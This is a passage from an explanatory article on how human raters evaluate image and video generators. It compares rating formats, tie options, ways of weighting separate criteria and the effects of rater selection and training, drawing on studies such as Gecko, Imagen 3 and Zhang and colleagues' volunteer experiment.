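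### Four ways to ask about alignment

*Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared four formats for asking people how well an image matches its prompt. Forty crowd workers spent 2,675 hours giving about 108,000 answers on images from four generators (Imagen, Muse, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5). Half of the roughly 2,000 prompts came from existing collections. The researchers wrote the other half, mostly with a language model, to cover skills such as counting, spatial relations and lettering.

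| Format | What the rater does | Alpha, existing prompts | Alpha, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point scale | Scores how consistent the image is with the prompt | 0.64 (0.36–0.78) | 0.58 (0.56–0.59) |
| Word by word | Marks each word of the prompt as aligned, not aligned or unsure | 0.76 (0.66–0.82) | 0.69 (0.67–0.72) |
| Yes/no questions | Answers questions that software has drawn from the prompt | 0.66 (0.57–0.72) | 0.73 (0.70–0.75) |
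| Side by side | Picks the image that matches the prompt better, or "Unsure" | 0.45 (0.39–0.54) | 0.55 (0.49–0.60) |

Each alpha is an average over the four generators, or over the six pairs of generators for the side-by-side format. The brackets give the lowest and highest values.

The two detailed formats produced more agreement than the five-point scale, presumably because narrower questions leave less to interpret. Three raters scored an imperfect picture of a raccoon holding a cat 2, 3 and 4. Apparently they had all noticed a fault and differed only over how much to deduct. Another rater took a point off a faultless picture of a giraffe, perhaps because it was in black and white. Marking every word avoids some of these problems but takes about 30 seconds longer per image.

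The detailed formats also have their own problems. When one prompt asked for more shirts than pizzas, raters agreed that the quantities were wrong but marked different words as the mistake. For "A church without a steeple", the software included a question about whether the church had a steeple, so a correct picture could lose marks.

The answer format sometimes changed which of two generators ranked higher. On the existing prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 ranked above Imagen on the five-point scale and in the word marking, but below it on the yes/no questions and in the side-by-side votes. All four differences were statistically significant, so an evaluator using any one format would have reported a clear winner.

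Raters' doubts may partly explain why the formats favored different generators. In the word marking, 44% of the ratings for Imagen were "Unsure", against 13% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. On the five-point scale, the figures were 20% and 10%. With the yes/no questions, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had more "Unsure" ratings, at 37% against 31% for Imagen. In each format, the generator with more "Unsure" ratings lost. If such ratings lower a score, the formats may have differed in how they handled doubt as well as in how they measured alignment. One pair of generators is too little evidence to be confident about this, but the possibility is a good reason to report how often raters were unsure.

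### Keeping only the prompts that raters agree on

Some of the conflict between formats came from prompts that are hard to judge. A rater who has never seen a bottle of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, can't say whether the picture shows one, and people can differ over what counts as "a futuristic sculpture". Wiles and colleagues therefore selected a subset of "reliable prompts", on which disagreement among raters stayed below half of the highest level observed for every generator and in all three single-image formats. They also removed cases in which every rater had answered "Unsure" on the five-point scale, which left 531 of the existing prompts and 725 of the new ones.

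The side-by-side votes were not used in the selection, so they are a fair test of it. On the new prompts, their average alpha rose from 0.55 to 0.62, and all four formats produced the same result for every pair of generators. On the existing prompts, alpha rose only from 0.45 to 0.47, and Imagen still beat Stable Diffusion 1.5 in two formats and lost to it in the other two. With both subsets pooled, Imagen won in all four formats.

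The drawback is that the remaining prompts are probably easier. In a separate check, Wiles and colleagues found that the new prompts with the most agreement averaged 21 characters, while those with the least averaged 82. Raters agreed about "five cats" and "a pink bottle" but disagreed more about scenes with several objects, named places and characters, or lettering.

But people do ask generators for such scenes. Generators also differed most on lettering in the 2026 Qwen-Image-Bench scores, so an evaluation restricted to reliable prompts could leave out much of what distinguishes current models. It could also hide real disagreement about what a prompt means. Reporting results on both the full set and the reliable subset would avoid most of these problems without requiring more ratings.

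### Scores or comparisons?

Evaluators disagree about whether raters should score outputs or compare them. *Imagen 3* used comparisons for everything except counting because scores from 1 to 5 are hard to calibrate across raters, and one person's 3 may be another's 4. Zhang and colleagues also chose comparisons because absolute scores can stay noisy even with detailed instructions. Otani and colleagues used scores despite the noise so that later studies could compare their results with them.

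Raters can use the same scale differently. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people scored captions from 1 to 5 for relevance to an image. Their scores rose and fell together reasonably well, but they gave different numbers. Averaging helps within one study because strict and lenient raters partly cancel out, but a difference in average scores between studies may only reflect a difference in raters.

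In the 2023 pilot, Otani and colleagues ran the specific wording with four groups of workers, each with different entry requirements. The Stable Diffusion images averaged 3.81 for fidelity in the least selective group and between 2.65 and 2.83 in the other three. The least selective group also had an alpha of only 0.11, so its members may not have been paying much attention. The other three averages are close enough to suggest that scores from similar, attentive raters can be compared. This may not hold over several years, because a rater in 2026, used to much better images, might score the same picture differently than a rater did in 2023.

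Comparisons avoid this problem but require many more ratings as the number of generators grows. *Imagen 3* compared six generators in all 15 possible pairs, with 2,500 ratings per pair, or 37,500 ratings for each question and prompt set. A seventh generator would add another 15,000. With single-image scores, each new generator needs the same number of ratings, however many are already in the ranking.

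Because alpha was lower for side-by-side votes than for the detailed formats, Wiles and colleagues suggest that side-by-side voting is less reliable for the same number of raters. The lower alpha is not enough to show this, and it would be surprising if comparisons are also easier for people.

Alpha depends on how much the items differ. When raters score single images, the items are all the images from one generator, ranging from complete successes to complete failures. In a side-by-side comparison, both images come from the same prompt, so both may succeed if it is easy or fail if it is hard. Raters then have to agree about the smaller difference that remains.

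An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an image's merit is the sum of two independent parts, how easy the prompt is and how well the generator happened to do on it. Each rater's impression is this merit plus a random error. The two parts and the error are each normally distributed with a variance of 1.

If raters report their impressions as scores, merit accounts for 2 of the 3 units of variance, and alpha with the interval distance is 2/3, or 0.67. In a side-by-side comparison, the same raters subtract one impression from the other. The ease of the prompt cancels out, which leaves a true difference with a variance of 2 and an error with a variance of 2. The differences that two raters perceive then have a correlation of 0.5, and the probability that both pick the same image is

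1/2 + arcsin(0.5)/π = 2/3

Chance agreement is 1/2, so alpha is (2/3 − 1/2)/(1 − 1/2) = 0.33. Alpha is half as large for comparisons even though the raters perceive the images equally well in both tasks. The exact figures depend on the variances assumed, but a gap like the one in the Gecko data could easily arise even if comparisons were just as reliable.

For a fairer test, evaluators could give both formats the same budget and the same images, run each one twice with new raters, and count how often the two runs favour the same image. In a related test, Wiles and colleagues checked how often single-image scores predicted the side-by-side winner. On the reliable prompts, all three single-image formats predicted it about 70% of the time on average, ranging from 63% to 76% across formats and pairs of generators. Some of the remaining 30% would occur without any change of format, because a second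 side-by-side panel would also have disagreed with the first on some prompts. Without that second panel, the share due to format is unknown.

Some recent studies use both single-image ratings and side-by-side comparisons. In *TECCI* (2026), on image editing, raters judge edited images one at a time and then give a single side-by-side vote on overall quality, because comparing every pair on several criteria would have been too much work. *ScoreDial* (2026), which adjusts traits such as how translucent a bar of soap looks, had 15 raters score single images to test whether the trait matched the requested level, and compare images to test whether the method did better than others.

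### Should raters be allowed to call a tie?

The neutral answer also needs careful wording. It is "I am indifferent" in *Imagen 3*, "Equally Good/Bad" in *TECCI* and "Unsure" in the Gecko study, and these answers mean different things. A rater who is sure that two images are equally bad is not "Unsure", and "Equally Good/Bad" doesn't record whether both images were good or both were bad. Format names can also mislead. *Fine-grained Image Aesthetic Assessment* (2026) describes its task as a forced choice, though one of the three options is "Equally favored".

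In a forced choice, a rater who sees no difference has to guess, and the guess looks the same as a firm opinion in the data. *ScoreDial* has no tie option in its comparisons, so it checks for guessing by showing eight of them twice. The researchers excluded raters who chose the same method both times in three or fewer of the eight cases, which is below the average of four expected from random guessing.

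In *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies*, Ye, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran the same evaluation with and without a tie option. They had trained a program, StruPO, to rewrite people's prompts so that generators produce better images. Fifteen raters compared images made from its prompts with those from rival methods on 2,000 prompts, judging aesthetics and consistency with the original prompt separately. The majority vote decided the result for each prompt. The researchers then removed the tie option and repeated the comparison with three of the rivals on the same images.

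In the table, the columns for ties left out and ties counted as half a win follow from the win, tie and loss figures.

| Rival and criterion | StruPO win / tie / loss (%) | Win rate, ties left out | Win rate, tie = half a win | Win rate, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptist, aesthetics | 54 / 22 / 24 | 69.2% | 65.0% | 65.2% |
| Promptist, consistency | 36 / 37 / 27 | 57.1% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
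| VisualPrompter, aesthetics | 48 / 18 / 34 | 58.5% | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| VisualPrompter, consistency | 39 / 32 / 29 | 57.4% | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o, aesthetics | 53 / 17 / 30 | 63.9% | 61.5% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o, consistency | 42 / 23 / 35 | 54.5% | 53.5% | 53.5% |

StruPO won all six comparisons, whether or not raters could choose a tie. The forced-choice results nearly match those from splitting the ties evenly, which suggests that raters had little preference for either system on the tied prompts. Leaving ties out makes StruPO's lead look larger. Against Promptist on consistency, it raises the lead over an even split from 4.5 to 7.1 points. The net win rate is safer for comparing studies that treat ties differently, because splitting ties evenly does not change it.

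Forcing raters to choose had no benefit in this study, and it hid that the panel saw no overall difference in consistency from Promptist on 37% of the prompts. This is only one study, and its panel was fairly large. With only one or three raters per pair, forced guesses would make the verdict on each prompt noisier.

### Asking raters for their reasons

Researchers can also ask raters to explain their votes. In *Emu Video*, a paper on an earlier video generator from Meta, Girdhar, Singh and colleagues (2023) call their version JUICE, short for "justify your choice". Staff first compared sample videos and explained their preferences in their own words. The researchers sorted these explanations into five reasons for quality (sharpness, smooth motion, recognizable objects or scenes, consistency between frames and amount of motion) and two for faithfulness to the prompt. In the evaluation itself,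 raters picked a winner and ticked one or more of these reasons.

The researchers compared Emu Video with an older generator, Make-A-Video, using five raters per pair, first without asking for reasons and then with JUICE, which asks raters to give them. Fleiss's kappa rose from 0.004 to 0.31. If chance agreement is 50%, two raters agreed on about half of the pairs without reasons and on nearly two thirds with them. The share of pairs with a three-to-two split fell by 28%, and the share with a unanimous vote rose by 24%. Both figures are probably percentage points, since relative changes of that size would be too small to explain the rise in kappa.

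Giving reasons may not have caused the improvement. Raters in the JUICE version also saw example videos for each reason, which is a form of training, and the list of reasons showed them which qualities were supposed to count. Someone who preferred a video because it was funnier or more beautiful could not select that reason, and may have voted on sharpness instead. Agreement can rise because the question has become narrower, as with the fidelity question in the 2023 pilot. A group that saw the examples but did not have to give reasons would have helped to separate these effects.

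Asking raters for reasons is useful even if it doesn't improve agreement, because the reasons show what decided the votes. Girdhar and colleagues found that Emu Video won mainly on sharpness and smooth motion, while Make-A-Video's few wins came mostly from more consistent objects. Meta kept asking raters for reasons in Movie Gen's votes on text alignment.

*FVH-Bench* (2026) tests whether generators produce images that could help someone do harm. Its five trained raters give scores from 1 to 5 and write a brief justification for each. Raters can then mention things that nobody thought to put on a list, but someone has to read and sort what they write, and two readers may sort it differently.

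## How are separate criteria weighed into one verdict?

If one generator wins on beauty and another on prompt alignment, ranking them requires deciding how much each criterion counts. Evaluators can leave this to the raters by asking one overall question, fix the weights before the test, or estimate them from choices people have made.

### Leaving it to the raters

In *Imagen 3*, Google's evaluators used the same three prompt sets for overall preference, visual appeal and prompt alignment, so the 2024 results roughly show how raters weighed appeal against alignment when left to decide for themselves.

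| Prompt set | Visual appeal | Prompt alignment | Overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench (1,600 prompts) | Midjourney v6 barely ahead of Imagen 3 | Imagen 3 well ahead | Imagen 3 well ahead |
| DrawBench (200) | Midjourney v6 slightly further ahead | Imagen 3 ahead by less | Imagen 3 ahead by less |
| DALL·E 3 Eval (170) | Midjourney v6 well ahead | Top three about level | Top four close, Imagen 3 slightly ahead |

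Imagen 3's overall lead was clearest where it was well ahead on alignment and almost level with Midjourney on appeal. The lead nearly disappeared where the best generators were level on alignment and Midjourney's images were clearly more appealing. We would expect this if raters cared about both criteria, but it also makes the overall verdict depend on the prompts. Using only DALL·E 3 Eval would have given close to a four-way tie.

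Meta's 2024 tests of Movie Gen against Kling 1.5 also gave different results on different criteria. Movie Gen's net win rate was +13.5 points on frame consistency and −10.0 on motion completeness. On overall quality it was +3.9, which Meta counted as on par.

These figures don't give a reliable estimate of the raters' weights, partly because raters were also supposed to consider how natural the motion looked. Even if they had considered only the other two criteria, and net win rates simply added up, consistency would have had 59% of the weight if the true result were +3.9 and 43% if it were zero.

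An overall vote can even contradict the vote on every separate criterion. In this invented example, five raters compare images A and B, and each prefers the image that wins on more criteria:

| Rater | Realism | Alignment | Beauty | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | B | B |
| 2 | B | A | B | B |
| 3 | B | B | A | B |
| 4 | A | A | A | A |
| 5 | A | A | A | A |
| Majority | A | A | A | B |

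Voting theorists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. Raters 4 and 5 prefer A on every criterion, but each has only one overall vote. An evaluator who adds up the votes on the criteria would therefore announce a different winner from one who asks the overall question, even though the raters are the same and each is consistent.

The overall question lets raters change their priorities from prompt to prompt, which is hard to do with fixed weights. For example, a misspelled word ruins a poster but hardly matters on a distant shop sign. But nobody can later recalculate the result for a user with different priorities.

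### Fixing the weights in advance

With fixed weights, the verdict is a weighted sum of the scores on the separate criteria:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where the weights add up to 1

The simplest choice is to weight all criteria equally. *TEXTCANVASBENCH* (Zhaoqianqian, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for posters, slides, app screens and other text-heavy images. Six graduate students, three per image, scored 900 images from 1 to 5 on four criteria: letter shapes, text correctness, layout and style, and meaning. Each criterion had a weight of 0.25 in both the human score and the benchmark's automatic score.

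Even with equal weights, a criterion has more influence on the ranking if the generators differ more on it. In the automatic scores for English prompts, the nine generators ranged from 50 to 98 on letter shapes and from 8 to 99 on meaning, so meaning could move the total almost twice as far. A criterion's weight also depends on how evaluators divide up quality. Layout and meaning would each have counted for a third instead of a quarter if the evaluators had merged letter shapes and correctness into a single text criterion.

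Sometimes none of this affects the result. GPT-Image-2 had the highest automatic score on all four criteria, so it would come first with any positive weights. The order of Z-Image-Turbo and Boogu-Image-0.1-Turbo is less secure:

| Automatic score, English prompts | Z-Image-Turbo | Boogu-Image-0.1-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Letter shapes | 91.5 | 89.4 |
| Correct text | 53.1 | 55.6 |
| Layout and style | 91.5 | 94.5 |
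| Meaning | 80.4 | 73.8 |
| Equal weights | 79.1 | 78.3 |
| Ten points of weight moved from meaning to layout | 80.3 | 80.4 |

The rankings by automatic and human scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.983, which is good evidence that the automatic scores follow the raters' scores. It doesn't show that the weights are right, because both rankings use equal weights and the raters never gave an overall verdict to test them against.

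The automatic score for meaning is itself a weighted sum, but with unequal weights. Facts stated in the text get 0.45, the match between text and picture 0.20, logic 0.20, the intended message 0.10, and the way lettering sits on physical objects 0.05. Zhaoqianqian and colleagues give no reason for these numbers. Weighting every check equally would still have produced unequal weights, with facts at 0.73, because 73% of the checks are about facts.

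Some evaluators weight alignment more heavily. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Generation Navigator*, describe a system that has a picture drawn, gets a vision-language model to review it, and then decides whether to keep it, edit it or start again. The reviewer gives two scores from 0 to 5, and the total is

S = 0.3 × visual quality + 0.7 × following instructions

The reviewer's rubric gives quality a weight of 0.3 and instruction following a weight of 0.7. A picture with no visual flaws but a small background object that differs slightly from the prompt scores 5 for quality and 4 for instructions, or 4.3 in total. A picture that shows everything the prompt asked for but has slightly distorted hands scores 3 and 5, or 4.4, so it wins. With equal weights, it would lose by 4.0 to 4.5. The system delivers the picture with the highest total, and its training rewards are based on the same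 score, so the weights also affect what it learns to produce.

In their sensitivity tests, Liu and colleagues tried several values for other weights in their training reward, but not for this split. They also compared the reviewer's preferences with people's, which is the right kind of evidence, but a good match for one split doesn't rule out a better match for another.

Weights are also easy to misread when the scores have different scales. Ye and colleagues trained their prompt-rewriting program, StruPO, with a reward that gave a weight of 0.6 to showing the right objects and relations, 1 to aesthetics and 5 to the similarity between image and prompt, as measured by CLIP. A weight of 5 on a score that hardly varies can have less effect than a weight of 1 on a score that varies a lot, so the CLIP score may not have mattered most.

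Fixed weights are best justified when the evaluator knows how the output will be used. A company that designs food packaging can reasonably treat a wrong ingredient list as a more serious fault than a dull background. Even when the use is unknown, publishing the weights before the test prevents the evaluator from later choosing ones that favor a particular generator. If the evaluator also publishes the scores on each criterion, as *TEXTCANVASBENCH* does, readers can apply their own weights.

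### Estimating the weights from people's choices

Evaluators can avoid guessing the weights if they have people's overall choices between pairs of outputs, along with judgments of each output on the separate criteria. A logistic regression then finds the weights that best predict the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + … + wₙ(aₙ − bₙ)

Here a₁ is A's score on the first criterion and b₁ is B's. The prediction depends only on differences between the two outputs' scores, so a criterion on which they score equally has no effect.

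*VisionReward* (2024) uses regression to weigh criteria for both images and video. A vision-language model answers a series of yes/no questions about each output, and each answer becomes a number. The regression sets a weight for each question by comparing the answers for two outputs with the choice people made between them. These weights can then be used to score any new image or video. The questions are grouped by aspect, so the weighted answers within one group give a score for that aspect alone.

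Suppose, with invented weights, that having the right main object adds 1.5 to an image's score and being sharp adds 0.5. Image A has the right object but is blurred, while image B is sharp but has the wrong object. The difference in their scores is d = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, which gives a predicted 73% chance that a person prefers A.

Estimated weights have a better empirical basis than weights chosen by hand because they can be tested on how well they predict choices on new pairs. But they describe the average taste of particular raters looking at particular outputs. They also depend on how accurate the model's answers are. If the model often misjudges hands, those answers will predict people's choices poorly and probably get a low weight, however much people care about hands. And if two faults almost always occur together, the data can't show which of them put people off.

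### Do people care whether the right objects are there?

In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) collected the kind of data such a regression needs but reported correlations instead of weights. More than 40 AI researchers each compared about 30 pairs of images from open generators that are now obsolete. The prompts included simple ones such as "a tiger standing by some flowers".

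One rater judged each pair of images by answering seven questions. Six were about which image was better on aesthetics, artifacts, anatomy, composition (locations and counts), style and "relevant objects from the prompt", and the seventh was about which was better overall. Raters answered on a five-level scale, from one image being significantly better to the other being significantly better, and could mark a question as not relevant.

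The overall rating correlated strongly with every criterion except the presence of the right objects. Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest that this criterion may be relatively unimportant to people. That would be surprising, since leaving out a requested object seems like an obvious failure, and a low correlation is weak evidence for their suggestion.

Suppose both images have the right objects in 90% of pairs, and other qualities decide the vote in those pairs. In the remaining 10%, one image lacks an object and always loses. If each side is equally likely to win, the correlation between the object rating and the overall vote is only 0.32, even though a missing object decides the vote whenever it occurs. With simple prompts, most pairs may well have been tied on objects.

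A halo effect may also have raised the other correlations, because the same person answered all seven questions about a pair. The effect should be weaker for a factual question, such as whether there is a tiger, which could help explain why that criterion stood out. Composition, which also depends on the prompt, correlated strongly with both the object ratings and the overall rating. This makes it less likely that the raters cared little about the prompt.

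The raters' profession is probably a smaller problem. On a subset of the pairs, their ratings had correlations of 0.75 to 0.88 with college students' ratings, depending on the criterion. The generators' Elo scores based on the overall ratings also had a correlation of 0.87 with those from ImgSys, a public arena. Agreement on individual pairs is less clear, because most pairs had only one rater. The researchers calculated alpha across the ratings for each generator, so it doesn't show whether two people would choose the same image from a pair.

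Parthasarathy and colleagues then gave the same questions to two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Unlike the raters' overall verdicts, Claude's closely tracked whether the right objects were present. GPT-4o's answers on the six criteria were only very weakly related to each other. The researchers conclude that a model can agree with people about which image is better while weighing the criteria differently.

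Part of the difference could come from the procedure. The raters saw all the questions on one screen, while the models were given one criterion per prompt, which would leave the models less room for a halo effect. The models also couldn't judge some criteria well enough to weigh them. In a separate test with rendered human bodies, half of them with impossible joints, a person was right 78.2% of the time, and none of the five general-purpose models did better than 52%. The models tended to reject valid poses such as kicking a ball.

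Regressing the overall rating on all six criteria would come closer to measuring their weights than separate correlations do. The result would be more convincing if one group of raters gave the overall rating and another scored the criteria.

### When does the choice of weights matter?

Often an evaluator does not need exact weights, and it is enough to check which weights would change the winner. Ye and colleagues compared StruPO with three rivals on three sets of prompts. In eight of the nine comparisons, StruPO led on both aesthetics and consistency with the prompt, so it wins with any positive weights. The exception was the comparison with VisualPrompter on COCO captions:

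| Criterion | StruPO wins | Ties | StruPO losses | Net win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics | 71% | 14% | 15% | +56 |
| Consistency | 31% | 33% | 36% | −5 |

If consistency has weight w and aesthetics has the rest, StruPO's combined result is

−5w + 56(1 − w) = 56 − 61w

StruPO's lead is zero when w = 56/61, or about 0.92, so it wins unless consistency gets more than about 92% of the weight. It leads by 25.5 points with equal weights and by 13.3 points if consistency gets 70%. Two readers who give consistency 60% and 80% of the weight would therefore pick the same winner.

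The calculation treats every lost prompt as equally bad, so a slightly wrong color and a missing main object each count as one loss on consistency. By an automatic measure, VisualPrompter's images showed 76% of the relations described in the captions, such as one object being next to another, while StruPO's showed 67%. Someone who needs those relations to be right could reasonably choose VisualPrompter, even though its images are much less attractive.

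### Can beauty make up for the wrong picture?

A weighted sum lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another, always at the same rate. It can therefore favor a picture that is useless to the user, even when alignment with the prompt has most of the weight. Liu and colleagues, for example, give quality a weight of 0.3 and alignment a weight of 0.7. A flawless picture that has nothing to do with the prompt, rated 5 for quality and 1 for alignment, would total 2.2. An ugly picture that vaguely resembles what the user wanted, rated 2 on both, would total only 2.0.

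Multiplying the scores makes it harder for a high score on one criterion to offset a low score on another. With the same weights as exponents, the irrelevant picture gets 5^0.3 × 1^0.7, or about 1.6, and the ugly one still gets 2.0.

A stricter solution is to set a minimum level of alignment and compare beauty only among the images that reach it. This suits uses where a wrong picture has no value, such as an illustration for assembly instructions. Raters then need to judge alignment by answering an absolute question, such as whether the image shows everything the prompt requires, instead of voting side by side.

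With side-by-side votes, the closest equivalent is to let consistency decide each prompt and use aesthetics only to break ties. The published percentages for StruPO and VisualPrompter on COCO are not enough to determine the result, which would require the votes on each prompt. If the two criteria were independent, StruPO would win about 54% of prompts and lose 41%. But its net win rate could range from −16 to +28 percentage points, depending on the aesthetic votes for the prompts that tied on consistency.

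A minimum also makes the result sensitive to small errors near the cutoff. If the minimum is 3 out of 5, one rater's change of mind can make an excellent image fail. For a similar reason, Ye and colleagues trained StruPO with a continuous function of the confidence that an object is present, rather than a cutoff. With a cutoff, a tiny change in confidence near that level can flip the object's whole contribution, while a large improvement elsewhere may not change the score.

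A strict minimum may also leave nothing to compare. In Johnson and colleagues' study, no image met every criterion for the racing boats. If evaluators compare beauty only on prompts where both generators pass, they will tend to keep the easier prompts. A generator that fails often could look excellent on the few that remain, so evaluators have to report the pass rate next to the beauty score.

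## How are raters selected and trained, and does it help?

Evaluators select and train raters so that they will apply a rubric the way its author meant. In two controlled experiments, from 2023 and 2024, selection and training each raised agreement, and training also changed the ranking of the generators. It is harder to show that trained raters judge better, because evaluators usually measure success by how well raters match each other or a reference the evaluators chose.

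### What a training programme consists of

Training usually starts with written instructions and worked examples. In the video protocol of Zhang and colleagues, each point to consider comes with an example and an analysis of how to judge it. Some teams also hold a calibration meeting. For *TasteRoute* (2026), a study of video generation for people with different tastes, nine raters first attended a meeting on the rubric, where they went over details such as what a text artifact looks like. They then judged videos against the rubric and, in a separate step, ranked them by personal preference. The researchers calibrated only the rubric part, which makes sense because training people to share a taste would have erased the differences that the ranking was supposed to record.

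Raters next judge a small trial batch independently, then discuss their disagreements with the evaluators. The five professional raters for *Reward Lightning* (2026) did this with 200 pairs of videos before starting on the real data. Some programmes then set a qualification test, in which candidates must match answers already given by the evaluators or a panel of experts.

Checks on raters continue during the work. *Reward Lightning* hid check pairs among the real ones, at a rate of 5%, and discarded the data of anyone who failed them. He et al. reviewed 10–20% of their raters' work and had raters revise inconsistent ratings. *Avatar V* (2026) describes a programme in which reviewers audit random batches of work by more than 100 freelancers. Freelancers who fall below the required standard must repeat calibration exercises, and those who agree more with the reviewers earn bonuses. These bonuses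 discourage careless work, but they also reward raters for guessing what the reviewer would say.

Raters' standards can drift, which is one reason to keep checking them. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one rater rescored some images after six months. The two sets of scores had a weighted kappa (a version that penalizes large differences more) of only 0.54, and the researchers' examples suggest that the rater had become more critical. This is just one person, but a test at the start of a project would miss any such change.

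Evaluators also limit how much work each rater does. In their 2023 pilot, Otani and colleagues allowed at most 40 tasks per worker so that a few people could not dominate the results. They raised the limit to 250 for the main study, in which 148 workers did about 101 tasks each on the COCO images. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026) reports limiting its 15 experts to 30 images a day to prevent fatigue.

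### Choosing among crowd workers

Otani and colleagues also used their pilot to test how much entry requirements matter on Amazon Mechanical Turk. On a single day, they posted its 200 real and generated images, with the more specific of the two wordings, for four groups of workers. Three workers from each group scored every image. All workers had to be over 18 and willing to see potentially offensive content. The other requirements were:

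- **Experience:** more than 5,000 completed tasks, with at least 99% approved
- **Location:** the US, Canada, the UK, Australia or New Zealand
- **Skill test:** three simple questions on judging image quality and matching text to an image
- **Master:** a status that Amazon grants to workers with a good record

| Requirements | Alpha, fidelity | Alpha, alignment | Median time per task | Mean fidelity, generated | Mean fidelity, real |
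|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 0.11 | 0.10 | 12 s | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| Experience, location | 0.39 | 0.26 | 16 s | 2.83 | 4.43 |
| Experience, location, skill test | 0.37 | 0.40 | 20 s | 2.71 | 4.32 |
| Master | 0.53 | 0.44 | 25 s | 2.65 | 4.58 |

The group with the weakest requirements worked the fastest, and its members agreed with each other barely more than expected by chance. A long record of approved work did not ensure careful ratings. Pay may be part of the reason, since at four cents a task, a rater who spends 12 seconds on each earns $12 an hour and one who spends 25 seconds earns $5.76.

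The hasty group's scores were also too generous. It rated real photographs only 0.97 points above generated images, while the Masters rated them 1.93 points above. An evaluator who hired the hasty group would still have found that real photographs look more real, but could easily have missed a smaller difference between two generators. More ratings from the same group would not have removed this shared leniency.

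Adding the location requirement coincided with the largest gain in agreement on fidelity. Adding the skill test coincided with a gain on alignment only, which is plausible because judging alignment requires reading English. But workers can fake their location with a VPN, and the skill test shrank the pool so much that the ratings took longer to collect. The Masters agreed most and did not delay the work, so Otani and colleagues used them for the main study.

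With 200 images and different people in each group, small gaps such as 0.39 versus 0.37 mean little, but the difference between the first group and the Masters is large enough to take seriously. This doesn't show that Masters are the best raters for every evaluation, particularly since Amazon decides who becomes one.

### Training volunteers

Zhang and colleagues tested whether training could make the volunteers whom most video researchers rely on as reliable as selected crowd workers. They compared three groups:

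- Untrained volunteers, who saw only the one-sentence definition of each criterion
- Trained volunteers, who first studied the guidelines and examples
- Crowd workers with Master status, who got the same guidelines and examples as the trained volunteers

Five generators, all now obsolete, made videos for 200 prompts. Pairing the videos for each prompt in every possible way gave 2,000 pairs, 200 of which formed a pilot set. For every pair, five raters from each group picked the better video on each of six criteria, for a total of 180,000 judgments. Each volunteer judged all 2,000 pairs, while 76 crowd workers divided their group's judgments among them.

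The table shows Krippendorff's alpha. The first two columns of figures measure agreement between crowd workers and volunteers, and the others measure agreement within one group.

| Criterion | Crowd and untrained volunteers | Crowd and trained volunteers | Crowd only | Untrained volunteers only | Trained volunteers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video quality | 0.185 | 0.411 | 0.451 | 0.224 | 0.339 |
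| Temporal quality | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.369 | 0.178 | 0.288 |
| Motion quality | 0.088 | 0.338 | 0.249 | 0.164 | 0.321 |
| Text alignment | 0.069 | 0.327 | 0.366 | 0.145 | 0.236 |
| Ethical robustness | −0.057 | 0.100 | 0.177 | 0.055 | 0.107 |
| Human preference | 0.167 | 0.281 | 0.297 | 0.195 | 0.284 |

With training, the volunteers agreed more with one another and with the crowd workers on every criterion. The trained volunteers also ranked the five generators in the same order as the crowd workers on all six criteria.

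The untrained volunteers ranked the models differently on some criteria. On text alignment, they put Videocrafter2 second, while the trained volunteers and the crowd workers both put it last. With training, Latte rose from fourth to second on text alignment and from last to third on human preference. The order on video quality did not change, although agreement rose there too. Gen2 came first on every criterion with or without training, but if the crowd workers were right, the untrained volunteers misranked several of the other models.

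### Better judges or a shared convention?

The crowd workers had studied the same guidelines as the trained volunteers, so the two groups may have agreed because they had learned the same convention. Their agreement therefore does not show that the crowd workers were right.

The alphas give a rough check on whether this happened. Two groups can disagree because their members are inconsistent or because the groups apply different standards. If both groups apply the same standard and differ only in how consistent they are, the alpha between them should be close to the square root of the product of their within-group alphas. For video quality before training, that is √(0.224 × 0.451), or 0.32.

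| | Expected under one standard | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Video quality, untrained | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Video quality, trained | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Text alignment, untrained | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Text alignment, trained | 0.29 | 0.33 |

The untrained volunteers agreed with the crowd workers far less than inconsistency alone would explain. With training, the shortfall disappeared. The other four criteria show much the same pattern. So training apparently taught the volunteers the crowd workers' standard, which probably came from the guidelines, and didn't just make them pay attention.

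The content of the guidelines therefore matters a lot. Under text alignment, they list two points to consider: whether the video shows the right types and numbers of objects, and whether its style matches the prompt. Neither mentions actions. If the prompt is for a running dog and the video shows one sitting, an untrained volunteer might well count this against the video, but the guidelines give a trained one little reason to. Videocrafter2 may have fallen to last place because trained raters noticed faults that others had missed, or because they stopped giving credit for something it did well.

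A fourth group, of crowd workers without the guidelines, would have helped settle this. If they had also ranked Videocrafter2 last on text alignment, a learned convention would be an unlikely explanation for the ranking. Evaluators could also train two groups with different but equally reasonable guidelines and see whether their rankings differ.

Six of the paper's authors, including the one who designed the protocol, were also raters. If any of them were among the trained volunteers, the results may overstate how much the same guidelines would help a newcomer.

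Agreement was low even with training. If two volunteers would agree on half of the pairs by chance, an alpha of 0.236 for text alignment means they agreed on about 62% of pairs, up from 57% without training. That can be enough to rank generators when there are thousands of pairs, but individual verdicts are still unreliable.

Zhang and colleagues don't think that trained volunteers can fully replace crowd workers. Volunteers have less varied backgrounds, which matters for subjective criteria, and they usually take longer. They may also favour a new model over older ones. This bias is a particular concern when the volunteers are colleagues of the people who built the model, and practice with the rubric is unlikely to remove it.

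### Training programmes from 2024 to 2026

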